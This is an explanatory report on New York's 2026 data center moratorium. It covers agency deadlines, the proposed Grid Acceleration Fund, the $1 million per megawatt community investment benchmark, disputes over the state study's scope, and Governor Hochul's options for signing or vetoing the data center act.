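The studies now differ less than they did. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* reports that the draft scope lists farmland and public health among the possible effects, but the article does not mention electronic waste. The difference over household bills is still the most important, because DPS could consider a protection and then reject it.

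In late August, Gonzalez also urged Hochul to sign the act because its restrictions were broader than the order's (*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026).

### What the agencies have delivered

The order gave state agencies several other tasks, some of which were due within 60 days.

| Task | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community Investment Framework | September 12, 2026 | Published September 15 |
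| Start of a DPS proceeding on data centers and the grid | September 12, 2026 | PSC used the case it had opened in February and issued a draft scope on September 17 |
| Data Center Interconnection Working Group | September 12, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Technical conference | December 31, 2026 | Held October 28 |
| White paper on connecting large loads | February 12, 2027 | Not yet due |
| New York Grid Acceleration Fund | No fixed date | Still only a proposal |

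The framework was three days late, but its deadline fell on a Saturday. The conference took place two months early. The agencies have kept close to the order's dates, but the study that determines when the pause ends has no deadline.

DEC is also reviewing whether its rules on water withdrawals suit data centers. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) notes that state agencies must consider whether water and energy use call for new regulations or reporting requirements. This could produce some of the information that Gonzalez's disclosure bill would have required, but the agencies may decide that no new rules are needed.

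### The proposed Grid Acceleration Fund

DPS must consider how to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers, including the cost of stranded assets, which are power lines or plants that the expected customer never uses. One option is a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. DLA Piper lists four things that data centers might have to do under such an arrangement:

- pay for grid upgrades in advance
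- cut their power use when supplies are short
- help pay for new clean energy
- contribute to an insurance pool

An insurance pool would spread the risk among data centers, but it might fail when customers needed it most. Suppose ten data centers each pay $10 million a year into it. If one closes and leaves the utility with $60 million a year in costs, the other nine still pay in $90 million, which is enough. If three close in the same year, the costs reach $180 million while contributions fall to $70 million.

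Several data centers could realistically close at once, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt many of them. The pool would need large reserves, or contributions high enough to cover several failures. DPS has not yet proposed a design for the pool.

### One million dollars per megawatt

The Community Investment Framework, written by Hochul's economic development agency, recommends that towns ask developers for at least $1 million in local investment per megawatt. *New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt* (2026) stresses that this is a voluntary benchmark, not a tax. The money could pay for roads, water systems, housing, job training or child care, and could go into a community-run fund.

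For the 300 MW project in the Town of Tonawanda, the benchmark would be $300 million, or 15 percent of the $2 billion the developer expects to spend. At STAMP, it would be $500 million for a 500 MW data center, but the developer has asked for about $1.46 billion in tax breaks, nearly three times as much. The framework sensibly advises officials to weigh tax breaks against a project's benefits, since a county could otherwise give away more than its host town gained.

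The framework also recommends annual public reports on jobs, energy and water use. It advises officials to limit nondisclosure agreements to trade secrets and other commercially sensitive information. A town with several interested developers could insist on these terms, but one desperate for a new employer might accept less, especially if a neighboring town was competing for the same project.

The agency's president, Hope Knight, acknowledged that data centers "are not major local job generators" (Ward, 2026, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*). Microsoft declined to comment on the framework, and Amazon, Meta and Google did not immediately respond.

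Reinvent Albany's *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) had urged the agency to favor measures for the whole community over "goodies to buy off individual residents". Most investments suggested in the final framework follow that approach. The June act's community programs, however, could also buy heat pumps and solar panels for households.

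In her July announcement, Hochul also proposed repealing sales tax exemptions for very large data centers, but the repeal would need the legislature's approval. Its effect would depend partly on whether it also covered exemptions granted by county development agencies, such as the one Stream has sought at STAMP.

In September Hochul also announced transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for data center developers and operators, according to *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026). The RAISE Act, New York's 2025 safety law for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, covers some of the same subjects, so the new requirements may have more to do with how companies run AI systems than with where they build.

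### The dispute over the state's study

The public originally had until October 20 to comment on the draft scope, with no hearings. Krueger complained that average New Yorkers would "look at you like you have three heads" if you asked them about the process. She argued in her October 16 press release, the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), that the study could not cover anything left out of the final scope. The PSC extended the period by two weeks, far short of the 120 days she and other legislators wanted.

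Environmental groups rallied outside the technical conference on October 28. They objected that the new deadline fell the day after a major election, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), and asked Hochul to follow the state's approach to fracking, a method of drilling for gas. New York began studying high-volume fracking in 2008, issued no permits while it did so, and banned the practice in 2015. A review of that length would make Hochul's one-year pause much longer than S9144's minimum.

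The groups also argued that the draft looked only at the grid's ability to handle data centers. This overstates the problem, because the draft also lists effects on water, wildlife, noise and much else, and calls for separate analysis of construction and operation. Their better argument is that the study is meant to inform the PSC's decision on changes to connection and cost rules, so PSC staff could mention a data center's effect on a wetland without studying the standards DEC should apply there.

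NRDC, a national environmental group, used its campaign page *Protect New York from Data Center Threats* to ask the PSC to define the study more broadly. It wanted the scope to name the construction, expansion and operation of data centers and the state permits and standards that govern them. In a November 4 letter, 24 groups also asked for defined roles for DEC and the Department of Health, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). Later that month, readMedia reported that New York City had submitted similar criticisms.

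These requests make Hochul's timetable harder to meet. A broader study with more hearings would be more useful to DEC and to towns, but it would probably take longer and so prolong the pause, which some of the groups would welcome.

Earthjustice's Liz Moran said the November 3 election had "confirmed" that Hochul was right to order a moratorium. People vote for governor and the legislature based on too many issues for the results to show that. Siena asked about the moratorium itself in its August poll, which is better evidence.

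### How the act reaches Hochul

In New York, the legislature normally holds a bill that has passed both houses until the governor's office calls for it. In July 2026, trade reporter Burns (2026) described the data center act as on the back burner in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*. Lawmakers passed more than 750 bills that year, and the act was among those still waiting in September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

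Once the legislature delivers a bill, the state constitution normally gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither, it becomes law without her signature. For example, if lawmakers delivered the act on Monday, December 7, she would have until December 18.

Once the legislature has adjourned for good, the governor has thirty days to sign a bill, and a bill she leaves unsigned dies, which is known as a pocket veto. The legislature's two-year term ends on December 31, so lawmakers have to deliver the act by then. Governors usually decide by the end of the year, but if the act arrived in the last days of December, the decision could come as late as January 30, 2027. Hochul used that extra time in January 2023, when she vetoed a wrongful death bill lawmakers had passed the previous June.

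Hochul could still sign the act despite the long wait, as she did with the cryptocurrency moratorium. Lawmakers passed that bill in June 2022, and she signed it that November, after the election. On December 2, 2026, Gonzalez spoke at a rally where supporters called on Hochul to sign the new act. Dalban reported that the act was then on its way to the governor, and as of December 5 she had not signed or vetoed it.

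### What she could do with it

If Hochul signed the act on December 31, its pause and the order's would both apply. DEC would also have to stop issuing new approvals for sites of 20 to 50 MW until the end of 2027. Larger sites would have to wait until both pauses ended. The act's permanent rules, including those for existing data centers, would also become law.

She could also sign the act in return for a chapter amendment, in which lawmakers agree to revise a law in the next session. Hochul negotiated at least five of these for a batch of 61 bills that she finished in late November, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). She made a similar deal when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the agreed changes rewrote much of it.

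A chapter amendment to the data center act could raise the threshold to 50 MW, drop the pause because the order already provides one, or ease the requirements for existing sites. The original text would apply from the day it took effect until the legislature passed the changes, which it usually does early the next year. Foley warns developers that a project designed to stay just below 50 MW could still face a 20 MW threshold if Hochul and the legislature reach a compromise.

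Hochul vetoed 21 of the 61 bills in the November batch, including one that would have stopped utilities from charging customers for certain legal and workers' compensation costs. She wrote that utilities could not entirely control those costs. She could raise a similar objection to the act's ban on approving new utility rate changes until a rate class for data centers exists. But Clark also notes that Hochul had approved a ban on charging customers for utilities' lobbying and political spending, so she does not oppose every limit on what utilities can charge customers for.

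If she vetoed the act, the order and the PSC's case would continue, but the renewable quotas, labor standards and required rate classes would not become law. Two-thirds of all members in each house could override her, or 100 votes in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. The act passed with 102 and 43, so supporters could lose at most two votes in the Assembly and one in the Senate. New York's legislature rarely overrides vetoes, and at least five of the Senate votes for the act came from Republicans.

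If Hochul vetoed the act in late December or January, lawmakers would also have very little time to respond. The sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it in the new legislature, where Democrats will hold a Senate supermajority. They would then be negotiating while Hochul pursued her own plans for 2027, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, include legislation on how to divide the cost of infrastructure for large data centers.
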